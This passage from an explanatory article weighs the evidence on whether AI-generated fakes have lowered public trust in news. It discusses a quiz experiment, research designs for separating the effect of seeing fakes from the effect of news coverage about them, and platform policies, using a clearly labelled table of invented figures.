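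Campante and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how much people trust a source from how much they need it. Suppose a newspaper is right 95% of the time and a social media feed 75% of the time. If fakes reduce these figures to 93% and 55%, readers should trust the newspaper slightly less, but its advantage over the feed grows from 20 points to 38. Unlike the buyers in Akerlof's market for lemons, who can't tell good cars from bad, readers can recognise the newspaper, so doubt about other sources may help it.

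The experiment has important limits. The quiz showed readers that telling real pictures from fakes is hard, but nobody tried to deceive them about the news. Most already paid for the newspaper and gave it almost the highest rating, so the results may not apply to people who dislike the press. The rise in visits came from heavy readers, while light readers' visits did not change. A separate survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 detected no effect on concern or trust. By then people may have been so familiar with AI images that they learned nothing new from a quiz, or the original effect may have been short-lived.

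### Separating AI from everything else

If trust fell next year, researchers would still have to distinguish the effect of AI fakes from that of news about them. Suppose they could randomly assign people to see many or few fakes, and a lot or a little news about them, for several months. The invented figures below show the share of each group that trusts the news.

| | Little news about deepfakes | A lot of news about deepfakes |
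|---|---|---|
| **Few fakes** | 50% | 46% |
| **Many fakes** | 49% | 45% |

In this example, seeing more fakes lowers trust by one percentage point, while reading about them lowers it by four. A survey comparing trust before and after AI became widespread would show only the total fall from 50% to 45%, and people might attribute all of it to the fakes themselves. The German quiz tested something like the effect of reading about fakes, but there is no comparable long-term test of the effect of seeing more of them. Researchers could run one without deceiving anyone by removing AI fakes from some people's feeds and leaving other feeds alone.

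Platforms' decisions also affect what people see. Meta directs users in the UK and many other countries to fact checks of false posts, but not users in the US. If trust fell faster in the US than in the UK, this policy difference could be part of the reason. Changes in how platforms rank news or verify accounts could also contribute, and they may happen in the same months as the release of a new AI model.

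To reduce the influence of politics, researchers could follow the same people over time and compare those who support the same party but see different amounts of AI content. Even then, people who spend hours on sites full of fakes may differ in other ways from people who don't. A better test would be possible if a platform introduced effective labels in some regions months before others. If trust fell by four points where labels came early and by six where they came late, and trust in the two groups of regions had previously moved together, the two-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the decline the labels prevented.

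Experiments provide good evidence that reminding people how hard fakes are to spot can slightly lower their trust in news, at least for a short time. Nobody has yet published equally good evidence that AI-enabled deception has lowered trust across society, so that claim is plausible but unproven. Existing surveys can't rule out a modest effect. If AI lowered trust by one percentage point a year, two surveys of 1,000 people would have to be about four years apart to distinguish the fall from sampling error. By then, most countries would have held another election, which could also have changed trust.
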